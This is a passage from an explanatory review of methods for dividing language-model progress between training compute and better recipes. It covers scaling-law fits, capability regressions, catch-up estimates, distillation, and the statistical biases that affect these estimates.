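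The measured effect of compute also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On an older version of the same leaderboard, scores on some tests jumped between the first two periods, and by the third period extra compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tests that were too old or had leaked into training data. An analyst who used only those tests might wrongly conclude that compute no longer mattered.

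Researchers can update the boundary without testing every new model. Testing a subset chosen to cover the whole range of compute produced nearly the same curves at about 20% of the cost.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

All these methods assume that scores follow a smooth curve. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities for which scores did not seem to follow one, and called them emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. A stricter definition also requires the jump to be unpredictable.

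Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from how researchers score the test, an argument summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of a correct answer is that per-token chance raised to the tenth power.

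| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount in each row, but on a test with 100 questions the first two rows would both look like zero and the last would look like a breakthrough. Ruan and colleagues point out that a steep but smooth curve can also look like a break when there are only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. Across their larger collection of models, the four tasks in the earlier table followed smooth curves.

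*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp jumps in scores remained even with continuous metrics. One proposed explanation is that a model stays at chance on a hard task until its pre-training loss falls below a certain value. That threshold could still be predictable, but a developer can't locate it from benchmark scores if all its models' losses are still above it.

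Irregular trends are also common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined training runs from two earlier projects and found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law. Some scores jumped, some went up and down, and some showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that only 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Not all of the other 61% are abilities that appear suddenly, and better measurement might reveal predictable trends in some of them. But a smooth trend on one benchmark doesn't guarantee one on another, so analysts need to check each benchmark.

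Van Adrichem and colleagues measured progress that ordinary scores miss by giving models part of the solution to each problem and varying how much. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP score close to zero on GSM8K. When the researchers showed them a worked solution with half its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The team then fitted one S-curve relating scores to both compute and the amount of help, and used it to predict scores without help.

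The strongest test used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. That model scored 25.9%, and the prediction was within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, because almost any slope fits two models with scores near zero.

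The method needs a worked solution to every problem. For the strongest test, a second, more capable model provided the hints by influencing each token as the smaller model wrote its answer. The method also required averaging several training runs for most compute levels. With only one run per level, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

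## Separating the effect of compute from that of better methods

Training runs within one model family show how much extra compute improves results when the recipe stays the same. To divide past progress between compute and recipes, an analyst also has to estimate how fast b, the quality of the recipe, has risen. Researchers have done this by fitting a scaling law that includes the date, by measuring k within model families, by running a regression on hundreds of models, and by tracking the least compute that has produced a given score. Their main estimates of algorithmic progress, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year, range from about 3 to 60.

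### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made an estimate that much later work has relied on. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each they had the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date and the loss on one of three standard text collections. They fitted

L = A/N^α × e^(−pt) + B/D^β × e^(−qt)

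This is the Chinchilla formula with an extra factor in both terms that shrinks them over time t, in years. It leaves out the constant E because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely.

A year of progress multiplies the first term by e^(−p). A developer could get the same effect by multiplying N by e^(p/α). In the same way, progress on the second term is worth multiplying D by e^(q/β). Training compute is proportional to N times D, so in natural logarithms effective compute gains p/α + q/β a year from better methods. The fitted values are α = 0.068, p = 0.004, β = 0.040 and q = 0.036, which gives

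0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96

At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every 8.7 months. The team's estimate, the median over many resampled versions of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gave a much wider interval for the yearly factor, 1.5 to 64.

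The fitted values suggest that nearly all the progress came from using training data better, but this part of the result is fragile. When the team resampled the data, a higher p came with a lower q, so their sum stayed fairly stable while the split between them varied. The formula also can't distinguish more efficient use of text from higher-quality text.

The team extended both trends over 2014 to 2023. On those trends, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Growth in actual compute therefore accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The team warned that no pair of models in their data shows a compute saving anywhere near 22,000-fold.

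Their second comparison used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. A rule is needed because the effect of each factor depends on what else has already changed. Suppose a model's error is 4.0. More compute alone would halve it, and better methods alone would cut it by a quarter, so both together bring it to 1.5.

| Order of the changes | Reduction from compute | Reduction from methods |
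|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Methods first | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Compute gets 70% of the credit and methods 30%. With more than two factors, the analyst averages over every possible order of adding them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this method to the predicted improvement between pairs of well-known models. Recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs are older designs that read text one token at a time.

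| Pair of models | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The often-quoted result that compute produced 60% to 95% of the gains is the range of estimates across such pairs of models, not an uncertainty interval. The estimate depends largely on which pair is chosen. For example, the 2018 Transformer and GPT-2 are only about a year apart, so methods had little time to improve, while OpenAI greatly increased scale.

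These results stop in 2023 and are based on loss on general text, so they leave out the gains developers have since made from post-training.

### Measuring k inside model families

Ho, Denain and colleagues used their Rosetta Stone capability scores to estimate k within single model families, so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of better methods for that of compute. They then calculated b = C − k ln F for every model with a compute estimate and measured how fast b rose among the models that set capability records. They left out models they knew to be distilled.

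The average k over three Llama families is 0.168. On the ECI scale, that is about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

or about 6. The three families disagree widely:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
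|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

The estimate is so sensitive to k because k affects it in two ways. A lower k means that more of the capability gain is attributed to b, and that each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value. They trusted that value less than the others but had no good reason to drop it.

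The design of the Llama families may also make k too high. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the small models are far from the best balance between model size and training text, and the largest is closer to it. Under the replicated Chinchilla formula, moving from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters with the training text fixed lowers the logarithm of reducible loss by 0.225 for each unit of ln F, while balanced scaling lowers it by 0.178. If capability behaves like loss here, the estimate from Llama 2 is about a quarter too high for compute under balanced scaling. This can't explain the odd value for Llama 3.1, because the same calculation gives that family an even steeper slope.

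Other choices also change the result. When the team estimated k from all models at once, it rose to 0.22, and the yearly factor for record-setting models fell to 2.7. They expected this bias because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so pooling them attributes part of the recipes' gains to compute. Including distilled models gave a yearly factor of 5. An ordinary regression of capability on ln F and release date gave a yearly factor of 20, with b rising by 0.37 a year, which corresponds to a k of about 0.12.

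The team also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. For these models, the factor was 9 instead of 6, so the most efficient recipes improved faster than those of the record-setting models.

### Dividing one year's progress

These numbers are enough to divide the yearly gain of 0.55 units in frontier capability. With the average k, recipes supply 0.297 and compute the remaining 0.253, or 46%. For compute to supply that much, its natural logarithm must have risen by 0.253/0.168 = 1.51 a year, which is 4.5-fold growth. The same steps with the lowest and highest k give:

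| k | From better recipes | From more compute | Implied yearly growth in compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.5× | 27% |
| 0.168 | 0.297 | 0.253 | 4.5× | 46% |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 4.3× | 53% |

The implied growth rates are close to the four- to sixfold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. They should also equal one another, because the amount of compute developers used doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of k. They differ because the published inputs are rounded and come from different sets of models, so the table is only an illustration. The gain of 0.55 covers every record-setting model, whereas the rise in b covers only those with a compute estimate and no known distillation.

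An analyst can also start from measured compute growth and attribute the remaining progress to better recipes. Compute's share is then k times the yearly growth of ln F, divided by 0.55. If compute grew fivefold a year, its share is 35% when k is 0.12, 49% when k is 0.168 and 59% when k is 0.20.

The fivefold growth rate, however, is for the models trained with the most compute. For most of the best-performing models after GPT-4, compute grew at most about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute's share falls to 13% with the average k, and the compute needed for a fixed capability would have to fall 17-fold a year instead of 6-fold. The result therefore depends more on which models are used to measure compute growth than on which of the three values of k is used.

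### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues used far more models. Their data cover October 2022 to March 2025 and come mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They leave out reasoning models, because the data don't record how much compute those models use to answer. For each model, the team fitted

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ F + period effect + developer effect + remainder

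The analysis uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for guessing. It divides time into three periods and includes separate effects for ten large developers and shared effects for groups of smaller ones. The remainder is whatever distinguishes one model from others by the same developer in the same period.

To turn an effect into compute, divide it by 0.789 and raise ten to that power. The last period's effect is 0.692 above the first, so shared progress was worth

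10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5

times more compute. The middles of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which makes this roughly 3.5-fold a year. A steady yearly rate fits the estimates poorly, though. The effect for the middle period is 0.702, so all the measured progress came between the first period and the second, and none after that.

Shared progress is also only one part of the rise in b. Each developer has one fixed effect for the whole period, so if a company improved its own methods faster than others, the improvement shows up in the remainder. The sample also has less information on compute than its size suggests, because 770 of the leaderboard models come from 211 base models, and fine-tuned versions of the same base model have almost the same compute.

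The team also applied Shapley values to these results to answer a different question, namely how much of the variation in scores among all 809 models each factor explains. Compute explains 32%, developer effects 14%, shared progress less than a tenth, and the remainder nearly half. The small share for shared progress does not mean it matters little for progress over time. Small and large models came out in every period, and the differences in score between them are much larger than the difference between one year and the next.

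For progress at the frontier, the team compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5:

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Remainder for the single model | −1.3 |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The gain attributed to compute is larger than the total gain. The team's main result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance, which is a share of each model's level of performance, not of the improvement. They put that share at 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, and concluded that the frontier had become more dependent on compute.

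Compute's share of a model's level depends on the amount of compute from which counting starts. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789, so a lower starting point raises compute's total without changing the contributions of the other factors. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would lower the shares, even though the models would be the same. Compute's share of the change between two models doesn't depend on the starting point.

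### Checking the compute figure for GPT-4.5

The frontier result compares two models, so an error in either model's compute figure affects it. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's compute at 10^27.6 (4.0 × 10²⁷) FLOP, which is about 190 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 and almost nine times its figure for Grok 3.

The hardware evidence makes this very unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at their full theoretical speed would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 2.8 × 10²⁷ with 8-bit numbers. Using the middle of both ranges, about 63,000 chips running for 122 days at 40% utilisation would perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers.

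Cost supports the same conclusion. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 4.0 × 10²⁷ operations would cost $5.6 billion, which is more than the roughly $5 billion Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024.

A third figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from Epoch AI's list of large models. Epoch AI derived it from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so using it here is partly circular, and it serves only as a low case. The next table repeats the comparison with each figure, keeping the published coefficients.

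| Compute for GPT-4.5 | Log-odds gained from compute | Share of the improvement since Llama 2 70B | Share of GPT-4.5's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10²⁷ (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.9 | 115% | 88% |
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ (hardware, middle of the ranges) | 2.0 | 78% | 77% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (benchmark scores) | 1.5 | 59% | 72% |

With the hardware figure, compute is still the largest source of the improvement but no longer explains all of it. Compute's share of the performance level is the same as for Llama 2 70B, so dependence on compute no longer grows. Mertens and colleagues also found that GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. The hardware figure shrinks that difference from −1.3 to −0.4.

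The published figure probably results from the inputs used for closed models. Mertens and colleagues took the parameter and token counts for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a site run by Alan D. Thompson. Thompson's figures for xAI's Grok models are total parameter counts, inferred partly from the models' capabilities. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, using its total parameters instead of its active ones in the 6ND rule would inflate its estimated compute.

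Because these inputs were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best model of the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, and compute was still the main source of improvement. But they put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for its 671 billion total parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Only 37 billion parameters are active on each token, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. With the main regression's slope, this correction lowers compute's share of the improvement over Llama 2 70B from about 80% to about a quarter, so the check doesn't support the frontier result.

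The slope is also uncertain. Among the larger models of the major developers, the team found that a tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by only 0.467, not 0.789. With that slope and the hardware figure for GPT-4.5, compute's share of the improvement would be 46%. However, if compute for the largest models is overstated, the slope would look too low, so neither value is reliable. A reliable estimate would require correcting the compute figures and rerunning the regression.

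The team's results for maths tests are similar. On MATH Level 5, shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times more compute, and compute accounted for 73% to 75% of frontier performance. When they added the ten reasoning models they had left out, compute mattered less at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

### The least compute for a given score

The most direct procedure, which does not require k, is to choose a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and then find later models that reached it with less compute. A line fitted to the logarithms of these successive minimums over time gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

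Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this as a check on their main result. They used overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide:

| Capability band | Models in the band | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 1.2–1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.4–1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 1.7–2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.9–2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.1–2.4 | 6 | 2× |

The median over all ten bands was 10-fold. The team also measured how fast capability rose among models with about the same compute. The median was 0.4 units a year, which is equivalent to 11 times more compute when k is 0.168. The two medians are close, but the individual estimates vary so much that the team gave them little weight.

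In December 2025 Aaron Scher applied the same procedure to models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI lists the median result, a 16-fold fall each year. The average, using Scher's own weights for the different score levels, was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Critics replied that the method was unreliable because its results varied so much between score levels, with one level giving a yearly fall of 30,000-fold. They also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The developers of these models may have used far more compute than necessary, which would make almost any successor look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the two models were not the main cause of the result.

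The first model to reach a given level of performance can still use far more compute than necessary. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points would imply that the compute needed for that performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. The gap reflects different training recipes that the two companies had at the same time, since a fivefold improvement in methods within a month is implausible.

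Errors in the compute estimates matter more here than in a regression, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A line through minimums tends to pass through models with underestimated compute. Critics also pointed out that developers trained later models more heavily for benchmark tasks, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer. Both make the training compute needed appear to have fallen further than it has.

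One comparison holds training compute nearly constant. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Using the curve of score against compute for other GPT models, Epoch AI calculated that this improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by two to five each year. The result comes from only one pair of models and one test, but it is well below 16.

### Why the estimates differ

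| Procedure | Models | Measure | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law with a date | 231, from 2012 to 2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× |
| k from model families | Record-setting models, mostly since 2023 | Rosetta Stone capability | 6× |
| Regression with period effects | 809, from 2022 to 2025 | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5× (shared progress only) |
| Least compute for a score | Most efficient models since 2023 | Average of benchmarks | 16× to 60× |

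Much of the gap arises because the estimates measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. The 6-fold estimate is for frontier progress, the gain that better methods give to the most capable models.

Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also train on the outputs of the model they want to match. The first developer to reach a capability has neither advantage and may use compute freely to get there early. An analyst who wants to know when a small company could reproduce today's best model needs the catch-up rate, but using that rate to forecast the best models themselves would probably overestimate progress.

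Mertens and colleagues' data include an example of catch-up on MMLU-Pro. Among models from major developers, the least training compute used to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When the team included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

Distillation accounts for much of the Minitron result. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down Nemotron-4, a model with 15 billion parameters, and then training the smaller version on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only this last step. Nvidia had trained Nemotron-4 on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times more than Flan-UL2 took. The method therefore saves compute for a developer who already has the large model, but one starting from nothing would need more compute than Google used for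 Flan-UL2.

Distillation also does little to advance the frontier, because a small model trained to imitate a larger one does not normally surpass it. This is a reason to exclude distilled models when estimating frontier progress and include them when estimating catch-up. That is hard to do in practice because companies rarely disclose which models they distilled. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a record-setting model, from GPT-4.5.

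The estimates also differ in what they count as compute. Nearly all cover only the final training run, and often only its pre-training. When developers shift work from pre-training to synthetic data, experiments or longer reasoning at the time of use, measured compute falls and b appears to rise. This distortion matters more for recent models. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods for reasoning let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. Data ending in 2023 can't include that gain.

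Finally, b includes the quality of the training data. Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, now doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly rate would make the later model's recipe about a million times more efficient, and their architectures don't look different enough for that. Ho suspects that most of the improvement came from better data, including synthetic data and distillation, and some from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Developers buy much of that data and spend billions of dollars on it, which an analyst would overlook by attributing the whole rise in b to new algorithms.

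### A best guess and what it implies

In February 2026 Ho reviewed several of these estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The guess counts all training compute, including post-training, and is higher than the 2024 estimate largely because that estimate covered only pre-training. Ho described the evidence as poor and said the number could change from one day to the next.

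Multiplying the natural logarithm of a yearly rate like this by k gives the capability that better recipes supplied each year. Subtracting that from total yearly progress gives compute's contribution. With k at 0.168 and total progress of 0.55 units a year, Ho's best guess implies that recipes supplied 0.39 units, or 70%, and compute 30%. At the lower end of the interval, compute's share is 79%. At the upper end, recipes would have supplied 0.66 units, more than the total, so a 50-fold rate is possible only if k is below about 0.14 or the compute of the best models fell. With Llama 3.1's k of 0.12, compute's share at a 50-fold rate would be 15%.

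## Biases in observational data and the study designs that would reduce them

Companies train models to sell or publish them, and in the resulting records compute, release date and recipe quality all rise together. This makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of recipes. Adding more models to the sample reduces some of the resulting errors but not others.

### When compute and release date rise together

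A regression of capability on ln F and release date estimates k, the return to compute, by comparing models that came out at about the same time with different amounts of compute. If compute follows the date closely, there are few such comparisons. Statisticians call this problem collinearity and measure it with the variance inflation factor (VIF):

VIF = 1/(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between ln F and release date. This factor is how many times larger the variance of the estimated k is than it would be with the same number of models and the same spread of compute but no correlation. The interval is wider by the square root of the factor.

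| Correlation r | 1 − r² | VIF | Interval is wider by | Models needed to match 100 uncorrelated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1× | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 2.3× | 526 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 10.3 | 3.2× | 1,026 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 50.3 | 7.1× | 5,025 |

In the invented example with one frontier model a year and tenfold growth in compute, r is exactly 1 and the VIF is infinite, which is why both accounts fitted perfectly.

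Collinearity affects the estimated split of progress between compute and recipes much more than the estimated total. If compute grows fivefold a year, adding 0.01 to k lowers the estimated yearly rise in b by about 0.016. The estimates that Ho, Denain and colleagues got from pooled models, model families and ordinary regression lie almost on a straight line with a slope of −1.6 when the yearly rise in b is plotted against k. They therefore nearly agree on total progress, although their figures for the yearly fall in the compute needed range from 2.7-fold to 20-fold.

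A more varied sample would reduce collinearity. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about a study of around a hundred image-recognition models, notes that adding models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help most. More than half of the models in that study used the same training set, so the study provided little evidence about the effect of data. Restricting a sample to frontier models makes collinearity worse, because it removes the small recent models that weaken the correlation between compute and date.

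### Developers choose their compute

Selection pushes estimates in a particular direction, whereas collinearity only makes them imprecise. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* examines the 2024 scaling law by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which includes the date as a variable and assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. In practice, some developers have better methods than others, and a company decides how much to scale up after small trials have shown how good its methods are.

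Whitfill simplified the law by assuming that only the amount of data limits the model and that loss has no floor. In the notation used earlier for that law, this gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − qt − βε

As before, β is the return to data and q is the yearly improvement from better methods. The new term, ε, is how far a developer's methods are above or below the trend for that date. The rate of algorithmic progress is R = q/β. Nobody records ε, so the analyst fits the equation without it.

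Whitfill's theorem has four conditions:

1. Datasets grow over time: Cov(ln D, t) > 0.
2. More data lowers the loss: β > 0.
3. Methods improve over time: q > 0.
4. Cov(ln D, ε) > −V, where V is the variance left in ln D after removing its time trend.

Under these conditions, in a large sample,

sign of (estimated R − true R) = −sign of Cov(ln D, ε)

If developers with better methods also use more data than others at the time, the estimated rate of progress is too low, because the regression attributes part of their advantage to data. If they use less data, the estimate is too high. The fourth condition rules out selection so strongly negative that more data would appear to raise the loss.

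The proof also gives the size of the bias. Let s = Cov(ln D, ε)/V, and let g be the yearly growth of ln D. Then Whitfill's results reduce to

estimated β = β(1 + s)

estimated q = q − βgs

estimated R = (R − gs)/(1 + s)

V equals the variance of ln D multiplied by 1 − r², where r is now the correlation between ln D and the date. As r approaches 1, V shrinks and s grows, so collinearity magnifies the selection bias too. Adding more models of the same kind does not reduce this bias.

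To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. Whitfill set the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half that study's estimate, and β to 0.37. The simulation used random values of ε with varying degrees of correlation with ln D, and Whitfill repeated each case 1,000 times.

| Correlation between data and quality of methods | Estimated rate | As a yearly factor |
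|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16.5% | 1.2× |
| None | 45% (the true rate) | 1.6× |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5× |

The percentages are rates in natural logarithms, so 45% means a factor of e^0.45. The formula above gives nearly the same numbers if ln D grows by 0.95 a year and s is 0.25 or −0.25. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much developers' methods are assumed to differ.

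The correlation between the scale of a company's training and the quality of its methods could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make it positive. But a company with better methods can lead the market without a huge training run, while a rival with weaker methods has to spend more to keep up, which would make it negative. GPT-5 and Grok 4 seem to be an example of this. One pair of models isn't enough to determine the sign for a whole dataset, and the sign may have changed over the years.

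### Whether progress is overstated ninefold

Whitfill also compared two estimates of β. It is about 0.37 in the Chinchilla experiments, where the researchers kept the method fixed, and 0.040 in the 2024 study, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062. Because β is in the denominator of q/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides the rate of progress, measured in natural logarithms, by about nine. Yearly progress from using data better then drops from a factor of 2.5 to 1.1, and total yearly progress drops from 2.6 to 1.2.

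Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two studies differ in many other ways. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepted that growth might be as much as nine times slower.

In their 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already offered a different explanation for their low exponents. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams have similar slopes despite very different exponents, so it is hard to distinguish the two laws with these data. They also refitted their formula with a floor on the loss and got very similar exponents, although they couldn't estimate the floor precisely from their data.

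Whitfill's own equations suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. To turn a true β of 0.37 into an estimate of 0.04, s would have to be −0.89. The estimated q of 0.036 would then imply

true q = 0.036 − 0.33g

This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. With the growth that matches the simulation, a β of 0.37 would mean that extra data alone cut the loss by 30% a year. The fitted trend from data and methods together is a fall of only about 7% a year, so methods would have had to get worse every year. The calculation uses Whitfill's simplified equation, so it doesn't rule out a large bias, but much of the ninefold gap must come from something else.

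A much weaker selection effect could still double the estimated rate for data. If the true rate were 0.45, an s of only −0.24 would produce the estimate of 0.90. This is about the same s as in the simulation with a correlation of −0.5.

### Errors in the compute estimates

Random errors in F make k too low. They spread the points out along the compute axis without changing their capability, which flattens the fitted line. If the errors are unrelated to true compute, date and recipe quality, then

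estimated k = k × V/(V + σ²)

V is now the variance left in true ln F after removing its time trend, and σ² is the variance of the error. Suppose the standard deviation of ln F is 2.3, or one order of magnitude, and 90% of estimates fall within the stated factor of the truth. The table shows the share of the true k that the regression recovers.

| Correlation of compute with date | Estimates within a factor of 3 | Estimates within a factor of 10 |
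|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 21% |

The regression wrongly counts the missing part of k as better recipes. For example, if the true k is 0.168, b truly rises by 0.297 a year, and compute grows fivefold a year, then with a correlation of 0.9 and estimates within a factor of 3, the regression would give a k of 0.116 and a yearly rise in b of 0.38. The compute needed would appear to fall 26-fold a year instead of 6-fold. This may help explain why ordinary regression gave Ho, Denain and colleagues a low k and a 20-fold rate, though selection could produce the same pattern.

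An analyst can remove this bias if a model has two independent compute estimates, one from its parameters and training tokens and one from the chips used to train it. The formula is k = Cov(C, second estimate)/Cov(first estimate, second estimate), with both estimates in logarithms and the time trend removed from all three quantities. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so they cancel out on average. However, few developers publish enough information for both calculations.

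Errors that grow with scale need a different correction. For example, counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models overstates compute mainly for recent large models, and averaging over more models doesn't remove that bias.

### Missing models and record-setters

Many closed models have benchmark scores but no published compute. Excluding them does little harm to the estimate of k if whether a model's compute is published depends only on its compute and date. For instance, losing all models above 10²⁶ FLOP would widen the interval but leave the slope correct wherever the straight-line relationship holds. Excluding closed models does more harm if the developers who withhold their figures also have better recipes than others with the same compute. The remaining sample then understates the quality of frontier recipes and, if secrecy increases over time, how fast b rises.

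Selecting models for their results also causes bias. Suppose a sample includes only models that set a capability record. A model trained with little compute then needs an excellent recipe to qualify, while a model trained with more compute can qualify with an ordinary recipe. Models that just beat the same record have nearly equal capability regardless of compute, so a line fitted through them would give a k close to zero.

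Both of Ho's studies select on results to some extent. When a paper listed ten or more models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues prioritized those with the lowest loss. When a model had several scores from different test settings, the capability study used the highest. Slightly more than half of the models in that study met Epoch AI's criteria for notable models, which include setting a benchmark record.

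Luck has a smaller effect. A record score partly reflects lucky measurement error, and the record tends to be luckier when more models are tested. If the number of frontier releases rose from 10 to 50 a year with no real progress, the expected record would rise by 0.7 standard deviations of the measurement error. With an error like that of Claude Fable 5's ECI score, this is about 1.5 points, or less than six weeks of progress at the current pace. That is small enough to ignore over several years, but it matters when judging whether progress sped up last quarter.

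### Designs that hold something fixed

Each of the designs below removes some of these biases. The costs of training assume H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Design | What it identifies | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare model sizes within published families | k for one recipe | Testing only |
| Retrain old and new recipes at several scales | The difference in b, and any difference in k | $14,000 per run at 10²² FLOP, $1.4 million at 10²⁴ |
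| Assign compute to recipes at random | k, free of selection | A series of training runs, some with inferior recipes |
| Assign compute budgets to researchers at random | How experimental compute affects the discovery of methods | About 130 researchers and their compute |
| Use outside shocks to compute | k at the frontier, if recipes don't respond | Mainly data collection |
| Test all models on the same questions | Comparable values of C with known errors | Running every model on every test |

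Comparing models within a family is the easiest first step, because differences in ε cancel out. If the analyst then uses the k from these comparisons to estimate how fast b rises, a correlation between compute and recipe quality no longer biases the result, provided that k is the same for all families and the analyst hasn't selected models for their results.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used model families to get a 9-fold yearly rate for the models with the most efficient recipes, with estimates ranging from 3 to 40. Pooling all models gave 3.5-fold, with an interval of 2.6 to 4.8, which is narrower because it uses many more models. That interval doesn't allow for bias, so its precision is misleading. Adding a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, changed the average k only from 0.168 to 0.1625, though the analysis then had to include distilled models.

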